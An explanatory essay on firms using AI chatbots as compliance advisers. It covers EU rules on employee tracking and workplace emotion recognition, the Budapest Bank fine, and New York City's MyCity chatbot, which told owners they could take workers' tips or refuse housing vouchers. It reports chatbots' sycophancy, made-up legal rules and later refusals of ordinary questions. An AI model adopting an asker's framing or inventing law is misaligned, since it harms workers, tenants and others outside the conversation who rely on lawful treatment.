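# AI Systems as Compliance Advisers: The Risks When Firms Ask Whether a Practice Is Lawful

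## What happens when a firm asks a model whether a practice is lawful

Compliance advice is advice on whether the law permits a specific practice. Lawyers, privacy officers and consultants have traditionally given it. Firms now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and some of their questions concern surveillance or personal data. A wrong answer to one of these questions can let a harmful practice go ahead as if it had passed legal review.

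In an invented but ordinary case, a product manager works at a home-repair company in the EU that has forty employees and no lawyer. The manager wants an app that logs each technician's location every minute and scores how long they spend on a job. The manager tells a chatbot that the company would like to track field staff during working hours, for scheduling and safety, and that everyone has signed a consent form, then asks whether this is allowed under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The model replies that employers may generally track location in working hours for a legitimate business purpose, so long as they inform staff and keep the data secure, and it offers to draft the notice. The manager pastes the reply into the project file under "legal", and the engineers start work.

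The manager's question contained nothing false, but it left out several facts that the model did not prompt for. The technicians drive their vans home, and the app keeps logging in the evening. The firm uses the score when deciding whom to dismiss. Staff signed the form because they might have lost their jobs if they refused, and consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely.

The repair company is the *deployer*, the firm or public body that puts a system or data practice to use and is answerable for it. The business that offers the chatbot is the *AI company*. If the tracking, as the repair company actually runs it, breaks the law, the manager has received a *wrong "permitted" answer*. A model gives a *wrong "prohibited" answer* when it calls a lawful plan illegal.

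A wrong "permitted" answer can come from a *legal hallucination*, a statement of law that is false or cites an authority that does not exist or does not support it. It can also come from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt the asker's view or framing when the facts or the law do not support it (here, the framing of the tracking as a safety measure). Or, as with the vans, the model may state the law correctly but apply it to only some of the facts. This last error is probably the hardest to catch, because a reader who checks the law will find that the reply states it correctly.

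What happens after the model answers depends on how people treat the answer. *Automation bias* is their tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking they would otherwise do. *Laundering* means giving a harmful practice the appearance of legal approval, so that people drop their objections to it, and it can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an engineer who feels uneasy about the evening logs opens the project file, finds a confident paragraph under "legal", and gets on with the work.

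### Why firms ask

Firms use AI for compliance work mostly to save time and money. JD Supra's *Artificial Intelligence in the Compliance Function* describes a survey in which 73% of those using AI for compliance work or investigations named time savings as a reason and 71% named cost.

The amount of time and money involved is harder to establish. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which tests models as assessors under the EU AI Act (the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence), cites estimates that an assessment can take up to two and a half days, cost EUR 7,500 per system and account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI project. All three estimates date from 2021, when the Act was a draft. They concern providers, the firms that build high-risk systems and put them on the market, so they offer little direct evidence about a deployer with a question about vans.

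The EUR 7,500 and 17% figures also measure different things. The EUR 7,500 appears to be the top of a range, EUR 3,000 to 7,500 per application for verifying compliance, in a table that accompanies the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The 17% comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), whose *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates the cost of meeting the requirements, such as those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, for an AI system that costs EUR 170,000 to develop. Verifying compliance is a separate cost, and EUR 7,500 would be only about 4% of the cost of developing such a system. The full 17% applies only to a high-risk system at a firm that meets none of the requirements already, as CEPS, the research institute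 that led the study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Certification by an outside body costs more than EUR 7,500. Renda and colleagues estimate it at EUR 16,800 to 23,000, most of it fees to the certifier.

These totals exclude external legal advice, for which Renda and colleagues found rates from EUR 250 to 1,600 an hour. Many of the companies they consulted expected to need it for every compliance activity. At those rates, ten hours of advice on the technicians' app would cost between EUR 2,500 and 16,000, while the chatbot costs next to nothing and replies in seconds.

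Small firms feel the difference most. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) accepted that small developers of high-risk systems would bear costs similar to those of large companies. The stakeholders Renda and colleagues consulted agreed that legal fees would disproportionately burden firms without in-house expertise. For data-protection law, which is closer to the repair company's problem, their study uses a consultancy's per-head estimate, which comes to EUR 33,000 to 49,500 for GDPR compliance at a firm of 100 people. Unclear rules add to these costs. In its Digital Omnibus proposal to amend the AI Act, the Commission warned that missing standards, guidance and compliance tools could increase costs significantly.

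Larger firms have specialists, but privacy teams are shrinking. ISACA, a professional association for information governance and security, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for *The State of Privacy in 2026* (2026). The median team fell from eight people to five in a year, and half of respondents expected a smaller budget in the next twelve months. Forty-nine percent saw a skills gap in understanding the laws that apply to their own organization.

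The departments that would otherwise answer the manager's question have taken up AI themselves. In FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026), 87% of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year before. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) got a lower figure, 52%, up from 23%. FTI Consulting asked 224 general counsel at firms with more than 1,000 employees about their whole teams, while the Association of Corporate Counsel asked 657 in-house professionals about active use in their own practice, which helps explain the gap.

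Compliance and privacy teams started later. Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), which a software vendor co-produced, covered 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. About 30% of compliance teams did not yet use AI, and another 27% had used it for less than six months. In 2025, 11% of privacy professionals surveyed used AI for privacy tasks, according to an ISACA release on Business Wire. A year later, 38% planned to do so within twelve months.

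The best data on small businesses come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Wadman (2026), in *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT*, applied automated classifiers to messages from more than 300,000 American users and estimated that at least 4 million people used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business. Among people already running a business, legal and compliance matters made up 10% of the use, just behind communicating with customers.

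Nobody seems to have counted how often people ask a model whether a particular practice is lawful. The most common task in FTI Consulting's survey was summarizing documents, and Wadman's single "legal and compliance" category is too broad to show how often people ask this kind of question. Company surveys may also miss managers who use private accounts. In a survey by Compliance Week and konaAI, 42% of leaders reported unmanaged AI use by employees. Dynamic Business reports a Gartner survey from early 2026 in which 88% of employees with access to a company AI system also used personal AI tools for business tasks.

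Much of this use does some good. In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey, 84% of leaders said that AI had made their departments more efficient, and 46% of the Association of Corporate Counsel's respondents saw potential savings in compliance work. Without the chatbot, the repair company might realistically get no advice at all. A manager who has never heard of an impact assessment, the written analysis of risks to people that data-protection law requires before high-risk processing, might learn of it from the chatbot. The best models that Marino and colleagues tested came close to the ratings of legal experts. Excessive caution can also do harm, because a wrong "prohibited" answer may lead a firm to drop a fraud check or a safety alarm that the law allows, so a model that refused everything would be no improvement.

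### The laundering argument

The case for worry rests on four premises:

1. The model sometimes answers "permitted" when the practice is unlawful.
2. The person asking tends to want that answer.
3. The people who review the answer tend not to catch the error.
4. The answer then silences objections, or makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

If all four premises hold, some harmful practices will go ahead that would have stopped, or at least met resistance, if the firm had never asked the model. The conclusion depends on every premise. A wrong answer harms nobody if a reviewer catches it, or if the engineers ignore it and object to the evening logs.

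A manager who wants a plan approved can magnify a model's small error rate by asking repeatedly. If the model answers "prohibited", the manager can reword the question, leave out the awkward detail and try again, stopping once the answer is "permitted". Suppose a model wrongly clears an unlawful plan 5% of the time. If each rewording were an independent draw, five attempts would yield at least one clearance with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real attempts are not independent. The same model will often repeat its answer, which lowers the probability, but each rewording may also present the facts more favorably, which raises it. Firms also have good reason to seek a second opinion when a model wrongly answers "prohibited", because they lose out by following that advice.

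Firms have always been able to shop around for a friendly lawyer, but a lawyer charges by the hour, may ask about facts the firm left out, and can lose a licence over careless advice. A chatbot removes the hourly fee and most of the professional risk. Firms will probably behave worse if a model replaces a careful lawyer, but they may well behave better if it replaces a guess, even if the model errs fairly often. The adoption surveys do not show which is more common.

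The surveys give mixed evidence about reviewers. ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI* covers a Paragon Legal poll of more than 250 legal professionals. Two-thirds had had to override or correct legal information from an AI system, so errors reach working lawyers regularly and the lawyers catch at least some of them. About 42% regarded ethics and compliance judgments as off limits for AI. In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey, only 42% of compliance leaders trusted the outputs of AI tools, and 48% were neutral. But these are self-reports, and respondents cannot report the errors they missed. Counting those requires experiments with planted mistakes. Lawyers' vigilance also doesn't protect the repair company, where no lawyer sees the reply.

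### The people outside the conversation

The technicians know where the vans go at night and could have corrected the manager's account in a sentence, but they do not know that the manager asked the model. Customers whose data a firm wants to reuse and people who walk past a camera are in the same position. A court hears both sides and a regulator takes complaints, but the chat includes only the manager, who wants the app.

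Research on models as compliance assessors has mostly set this problem aside. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such work typically assumes complete and clear facts, while real situations are ambiguous and incomplete. In its method, the model works through a fixed set of questions about whether a law applies and about the law's general principles and detailed provisions before it reaches a view. These questions could reveal a gap in the manager's account, but the manager would still have to fill it, and may not know the answer or may prefer not to give it.

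Data-protection law does require impact assessments to consider the people affected. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data the firm uses, and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, the firm must also seek the views of those people or their representatives. A model can draft the assessment but cannot consult them, and the drafts have gaps. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models each write an impact assessment 20 times at each of four levels of instruction, for 400 drafts in all. The drafts reliably covered the types of data and the identified risks, but compliance mechanisms appeared less than half the time on average, and some models left out limits on storage or the risk that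 remains after safeguards.

Drafts were much more consistent when the prompt gave detailed instructions. On a scale where 1 means that every draft contained the same fields, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.49 when the prompt quoted the legal text and 0.77 when it spelled out 21 required items. GPT-4o is now an old model and three of the other four were small, so today's strongest systems may well do better. But someone who can list the 21 items already knows most of what an impact assessment needs. The manager at the repair company, who needs the help more, would have written a two-line prompt.

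Bücheler and colleagues also report the legal scholar Douwe Korff's observation that companies are used to assessing risks to the company, whereas an impact assessment concerns risks to individuals. The manager followed the corporate habit, asking what the firm may do to run its schedule and mentioning the technicians only as people who had signed a form. If one of them later discovers the evening logs and complains, the app will already be running and the company will have a paragraph on file describing it as lawful.

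## A worked question: may a call centre analyse its staff's emotions?

A call centre in the EU wants to buy software that scores its agents' stress and friendliness from the sound of their voices. The vendor calls the product "wellbeing analytics". Team leaders would see the scores every day and offer help to agents who seem to be struggling. The head of HR describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether it is legal.

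This employer is invented, like the home-repair company, but real ones do much the same. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes a survey of British call centres in telecoms and finance. Of the respondents, 81.3% faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis (software that estimates a speaker's mood). Union representatives said the scores could change an agent's variable pay by up to 40%. Workers could not see the criteria and feared penalties for their tone or accent.

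The AI Act prohibits using the software on staff in the EU. Most of this answer comes from one sentence of the Act, but a model must read that sentence together with two definitions and an exception, and know which version of the Act is in force.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this sentence, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

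The European Commission published its interpretation of the ban in February 2025, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Some of the conditions are easy to apply here. The employer would be using the system, and the vendor would also break the law by selling it for this purpose. The agents are at work even if they take calls from home, because the Commission counts virtual spaces and mobile sites as workplaces. Its interpretation also covers contractors, trainees and job applicants.

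It is harder to show that the software infers emotions. Recital 18 of the Act lists emotions such as happiness, sadness, contempt and amusement, but not stress or friendliness. The list only gives examples, though, and the Commission wants "emotion" read broadly. It also warns firms against avoiding the ban by referring to attitudes instead. Software that detects an angry attitude in someone's voice is recognizing an emotion, and a friendliness score seems to measure the opposite end of the same scale.

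The ban's application to stress is less clear. The Commission evidently thinks the ban covers general monitoring of stress levels, because it writes that employers may not rely on the health and safety exception for it, and they would need an exception only if the ban applied. But a vendor could argue that stress, which affects the heart and hormones as well as mood, is a physical state like pain and fatigue, which the Act excludes.

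The ban would not stop the call centre from measuring how loudly its agents speak. Detecting that someone has raised their voice or is whispering does not count as emotion recognition, so long as nobody uses it to infer how the person feels.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it as limited to systems that infer emotions from such data. This keeps the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f) also does not use the term "emotion recognition system", which Article 3(39) defines as a system that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission's reading does not change the result for the call centre's voice software. Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural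 characteristics, and the Commission counts the voice among them.

The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety uses narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. General wellbeing does not qualify, although the word "wellbeing" in the product's name may sound medical. A system meant to detect burnout or depression at work remains illegal, as does one that assesses motivation or job satisfaction. "Safety" covers life and health but not, for example, protection against theft. Even a medical or safety use must be strictly necessary, and the employer must look for less intrusive ways to achieve the same thing.

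The guidelines also cover almost exactly this case. A call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger, breaks the law. The Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not go to HR and cannot affect the agent's assessment, promotion or working relationship. The head of HR could perhaps ask the vendor for a version that shows the scores only to the agent. This would carry some risk, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for training and the permission comes only from the guidelines.

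The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), which leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court could read "medical reasons" more broadly, and an employer with a serious occupational-health programme might want to argue that it should. But that argument would justify at most half of the product, since it is hard to think of a medical reason for scoring friendliness.

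### Data-protection law

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so a system must comply with both. An employer cannot use software that the AI Act bans, even if it complies with the GDPR. If the facts change and the ban no longer applies, the employer must still comply with the GDPR.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis for using the recordings in this way. Consent is a poor basis for the same reason as at the repair company. The most likely alternative is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the employer has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary to serve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. An employer that could find out who is struggling by asking staff would have trouble showing that the analysis is necessary.

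Article 9 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including health data and biometric data that a firm uses to identify someone uniquely. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition, as the Commission points out in a footnote. A firm that analyses voices to score stress, without trying to recognize the speakers, therefore processes biometric data under the AI Act but not under Article 9. The stress score may still be health data. If the employer argues that the software has a medical purpose, to fit the AI Act's exception, it becomes harder to deny that the scores concern health. Article 9 allows the use of health data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or occupational medicine.

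The employer would almost certainly also need an impact assessment under Article 35, since continuously scoring agents' voices, with possible effects on their pay, is likely to count as high-risk processing. The employer must then address the risks it identifies. A Hungarian bank was faulted for failing to do so.

### Budapest Bank

On 8 February 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority (NAIH) fined Budapest Bank HUF 250 million for analysing the emotions of people who called its customer service. NAIH's summary puts the fine at about EUR 650,000. It appears in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on the website of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities.

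The bank recorded every call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the caller's emotional state, then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days. The law firm CMS reports in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* that the bank also used them to rate its call-handling staff.

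The bank acknowledged in its impact assessment that the processing used AI and posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights. It assessed its legitimate interests in a separate document. NAIH found that neither document contained any real measure to reduce the risk. The bank's documents said that customers would be informed and could object, but it told them nothing about the emotion analysis and had no technical means of handling an objection. It knew this when it planned the system. *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the bank admitted leaving out information about the emotion analysis because it would have made the introduction to each call too long. DLA Piper, another law firm, reports that the bank merely asserted that the processing was necessary when it carried out the balancing test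 that legitimate interests require.

NAIH found serious, long-running breaches, including of the rules on legal basis, purpose, transparency and the right to object. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* (2022) notes that the authority also considered the software poor at predicting customers' emotions, which further weakens any claim that the bank needed it. The bank had also analysed its employees' voices to measure their performance, and Lewis Silkin reports that it had no protections in place for them. NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and allowed the rest of the processing to continue only if the bank brought it into line with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

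The decision is a limited precedent. CMS notes that NAIH did not declare AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself, so a bank with a sound legal basis and honest notices might still be able to do it. The breaches in NAIH's summary do not include Article 9 or Article 35, so the case gives little support to the view that emotion scores are sensitive data under the GDPR. It does show that a firm can correctly identify a high risk in writing and then carry on as before. This is *symbolic compliance*, in which a firm uses policies, forms and certificates to signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct the law regulates. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a firm can now use such tools to produce documents like the bank's in minutes.

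### Changing one fact at a time

The AI Act's ban does not apply if the call centre scores its customers and not its staff. The Commission gives the example of a call centre that tracks callers' anger or impatience to help its employees cope. The system would instead be "high-risk" under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which brings duties such as human oversight. Under Article 50, the firm must also tell callers that it is using emotion recognition. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The GDPR also applies, and the Budapest Bank case shows how a firm can breach it.

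A model's answer should also depend on whether the software analyses both voices on the line. The Commission accepts that some systems, such as those that detect aggression in a football crowd, will inevitably capture security staff too. It treats these systems as outside the ban if they are not meant to assess employees, but expects the firm to take precautions and ensure that staff are not harmed as a result. A call centre would find it harder to argue that capturing staff is unavoidable, because it can often record agent and caller on separate channels.

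Now suppose the agents answer customers by written chat, and the software scores the friendliness of their messages. On the Commission's reading, the ban does not apply, because written text is not biometric data. If the software also analyses how the agents type, the ban does apply, because keystroke patterns are biometric data. A spoken call is harder to classify if software first transcribes it and then scores only the words. None of the Commission's examples in this part of the guidelines covers that case. The reasoning about written chat seems to put it outside the ban, which would give vendors an easy way around the rule.

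All of this depends on the biometric requirement, which the Commission took from the definition in Article 3(39). If the Court of Justice preferred the literal wording of Article 5(1)(f), scoring agents' chat messages for emotion would also be illegal. A good adviser would therefore answer that the chat software is probably outside the ban, and add that systems for evaluating workers are generally high-risk under Annex III, whether or not they use biometric data.

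A safety purpose can also change the answer, but only if there is a real danger. The Commission accepts that an employer may monitor stress or concentration where a lapse would pose a specific danger, for example among people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals. The employer may not use the data to judge the workers' performance. Call-centre agents face no comparable danger, so calling the software a safety tool would not help. The home-repair company, however, could install a system that warns technicians when they are too tired to drive. It would not need the exception, because fatigue does not count as an emotion.

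Moving the call centre to Illinois changes the answer most. If the agents and managers are all there, the AI Act does not apply unless the firm uses the scores in the EU. For example, it would apply if a head office in Dublin used them to rank the agents, because Article 2 covers foreign deployers whose systems produce output for use in the Union. The main Illinois statute on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, does not ban inferring emotions. It requires a firm that collects voiceprints to explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and to obtain a written release. An employer may make that release a condition of employment, which is nearly the opposite of the GDPR's approach to consent. It is debatable whether software that measures only pitch and tempo collects a voiceprint. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have also had to tell workers when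 they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. With proper notice and signed releases, the software may well be legal.

That conclusion would not hold in every other state. In September, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) reported on AB 1883, a bill that would prohibit employers from using AI to read or infer workers' emotional states. In October, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) said employers faced the prospect of a statewide ban on mood-predicting technology. A model would have to look up what happened to the bill before advising a Californian firm.

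### How an old date misleads

EU law also changed when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the start date of the ban on inferring emotions at work, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It also added bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

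Suppose a bank asks in December 2026 whether the high-risk rules already apply to software that scores its customers' moods. A model trained in early 2026 would answer yes, and the bank might abandon a lawful system or rush to meet requirements that are still a year away. The opposite mistake, treating a rule in force as delayed, would do more harm to the agents. A model trained only on the news that the EU "delayed the AI Act" could tell the head of HR that the ban on scoring staff is on hold. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, explains that the amendment did not roll back any rule already in force.

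A similar confusion could arise over systems that firms already use. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that a private firm put into service before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bans apply no matter when a system was put into service. A call centre that has scored its agents' moods since 2023 therefore has to stop, but a bank that has scored its callers' moods since then may be able to avoid the high-risk rules for years.

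The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the workplace ban, as Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) points out. A model that relied on commentary from that year could describe the draft accurately and wrongly conclude that the call centre may go ahead.

*Retrieval*, which lets a model search a collection of documents and base its answer on what it finds, should reduce these errors, but many of the documents are out of date. In February 2025, BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* said the Act would apply in full from 2 August 2026, which was a fair summary at the time but is now wrong. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) was published on 28 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, and still gave 2 August 2026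 as the start of new duties for employers who use AI in hiring and performance evaluation. A model that ranks recent news above older legal texts could repeat this error.

### Where a model could go wrong

A model that answers the head of HR's question could make a mistake at any of six points:

1. It may use the wrong definition. If it classes stress as a physical state, or applies the GDPR's narrower meaning of biometric data to the AI Act, it will wrongly conclude that the ban does not cover the software.
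2. It may stretch the exception, for example by treating any concern for employees' health as a "medical reason".
3. It may apply the law of the wrong place. A head of HR who mentions an American parent company could get an answer based on American law, even though the agents work in Kraków. An answer based only on EU law may also be incomplete, because the AI Act allows member states to protect workers more strictly.
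4. It may rely on an old date or an old draft. This can produce a wrong "permitted" answer about staff or a wrong "prohibited" answer about customers.
5. It may fail to ask for a missing fact. The head of HR did not say whether the scores would affect bonuses or whether the agents could switch the system off. Neither fact would save the version that team leaders can see, but the answer about a training version depends on what happens to the scores.
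6. It may accept the label. If the model adopts the phrase "wellbeing analytics", a form of sycophancy that researchers have tested in other settings, it may go on to give an accurate account of the law on staff wellbeing programmes, most of which are perfectly legal. The employer would still be buying software that infers emotions from its agents' voices.

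## New York City's chatbot for business owners

Answering the call centre's question requires two EU laws and several definitions. In 2024, New York City's official chatbot gave wrong answers to much easier questions, such as whether an employer may keep part of a waiter's tips. Journalists published its answers, and the city's auditors later ran their own tests.

### The launch

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring city services together. In the announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023), the city promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. From the start, the topics included compliance with regulations and ways to avoid fines.

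The bot ran on Microsoft's cloud and used OpenAI's models. At the launch, recorded in the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams argued that an AI that searches the whole internet will pick up misinformation. The city had therefore limited the bot to sources it knew were accurate, and Adams said this would make its answers accurate too. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told owners they would never again have to search page after page for information. When reporters asked what the bot had cost, the officials gave no figure.

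Kim was still confident at a panel the following March. Air Canada had recently been sued because its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said in a recording obtained by the local newsroom THE CITY, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

### Three wrong answers

On 29 March 2024, The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, published with THE CITY and Documented, two other newsrooms, the results of its tests of the bot. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* describes the bot's errors in housing, labour and consumer law.

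When asked whether a boss could take a share of workers' tips, the chatbot answered, "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips." Quartz asked the same question and got a similar reply. Section 196-d of New York's Labor Law prohibits employers from demanding or accepting any part of an employee's tips, directly or indirectly. Employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage, but they can't keep the money. An owner who followed the advice would have been taking wages from waiters and bartenders, who had no way of knowing that the advice came from a chatbot.

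The bot also told The Markup that a restaurant could go cash-free, because there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash". The city council had passed a law requiring this in 2020, to protect customers who have no bank account. TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* reports that Reuters got the same wrong answer a week after The Markup did.

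The Markup asked the bot whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, including federal Section 8 vouchers. "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance," it replied. Quartz notes that New York has banned discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income since 2008. A narrow exception covers small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. Anywhere else, a landlord who relied on the answer to reject someone who needed a voucher to pay the rent would have broken the law.

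In all three answers, the bot wrongly treated a practice as permitted, although the last answer begins with "no". In each case, the person harmed would have been someone outside the conversation. Most of the other published errors also favoured the business or the landlord. For example, the bot said that businesses could hide funeral prices, and it told Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, that a landlord could lock out a tenant. This pattern may reflect what the journalists asked and chose to print, so it is weak evidence that the bot tended to answer "permitted" in general.

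### Why official sources did not prevent the errors

Outsiders can only infer what went wrong, but the answer about tips offers a good clue. The bot linked to a real page on the city's business website about payroll and tip reporting. According to Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024), that page does not cover whether employers may take tips. The system seems to have found a page on a related subject, and the model to have made up the missing rule. The link may have made this legal hallucination worse, since an owner who glanced at the page would have found official text about tips and nothing that contradicted the bot.

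The bot's answer about cash suggests a different fault. "There are no regulations" is a claim about all of the city's law, and a search of 2,000 pages cannot establish it. Either those pages did not include the 2020 law or the bot failed to find it there. In both cases, the bot should have answered that it had found nothing on the subject.

The choice of source pages probably contributed to the chatbot's errors. In a reply published with an audit by the New York City Comptroller, the city's technology office described the original sources as step-by-step guidance on opening and running small businesses, with information on taxes, registration, licences and training. Pages like these can explain how to get a permit without listing everything an owner is forbidden to do. Housing law was even further from their subject, but the chatbot answered questions about it.

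Restricting the sources keeps out some misinformation, as Adams said, but the model can still misstate a page's contents or make up information to fill a gap between two pages.

The bot's false answers opened with a plain "yes" or "no", as correct ones might, so their wording gave users no sign of the error. The city told visitors that it had trained the bot to provide "official NYC Business information" and suggested that they check answers against the links, but The Markup found that the bot often gave no links.

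Repeating a question was not a reliable way to check the chatbot's answer. Quartz asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers and got the correct answer, that they did. One Markup reporter also got the correct answer once. But when ten Markup staff members each asked, all ten got the wrong answer. An owner who asked three or four times and got the same wrong answer might reasonably have taken the agreement as confirmation.

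In September 2024 the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told the city council that the chatbot had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). It is unclear which model gave the answers in March, but both are now several generations old, and a current model would probably get all three questions right.

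The questions were easy, however. A single rule settled each one, and only the voucher question depended on a fact the user might have left out. None concerned surveillance or personal data, where the answer tends to depend more on the facts. The case therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model in 2026 would wrongly approve the home-repair company's tracking app, and the error rates of newer retrieval tools must be tested separately. The case is still strong evidence against assuming that advice is safe because it draws on official sources.

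### The mayor's defence

Mayor Adams kept the bot online. At a press conference on 2 April 2024, he conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" and said the city would fix it, according to the Associated Press article *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes and got better.

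This argument has some merit, because no developer finds every fault before release, and users did uncover errors that the city could then correct. But an owner who gets bad advice about tips may never notice, whereas a driver who gets bad directions usually does, and loses some time. The owner's mistake also takes money from waiters, who had not agreed to take part in a trial. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

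The city also seems to have done little to find the errors itself. When auditors later recommended structured tests of the bot for flaws, the technology office replied that it already ran them. It supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence, but the auditors thought the summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

### Disclaimers and a narrower bot

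The page originally carried a small note that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the investigation, the city put up a more prominent warning that the bot was a beta product and that users should double-check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice.

That warning is hard to reconcile with the launch, when the city offered the bot as a source of compliance information that would save owners from reading its web pages. Now the city was asking them to read the pages as well. Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for restaurants and bars and had welcomed the portal in 2023, objected to having to go back to lawyers after asking the bot a question. The bot's answers did not reflect the warning. When The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

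The false answers continued too. Offenhartz reports that the day after the press conference, the bot suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as the restaurant told its customers.

Over the next two years the city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the bot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Visitors eventually had to accept the bot's limitations before they could use it. The city also expanded what the bot covered, adding material from 311, the city's general information line, in March 2025.

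The bot then began to refuse questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes an official review of 48 such questions, including 23 about government services that the bot had left unanswered. One of them was who the mayor was. The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line. The bot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. A refusal does less harm than a false "yes", but the owner still needs to get an answer elsewhere.

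### How often the bot was wrong

The city's main reply to the investigation in 2024 was that the bot had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the technology office, added that it informed users of the risks. The bot may well have given thousands of accurate answers and still made every error The Markup found. Correct answers about permits would not help a tenant whose landlord had received a wrong answer about vouchers. Judging the bot requires knowing how many of its answers were wrong, and Brown did not give a number.

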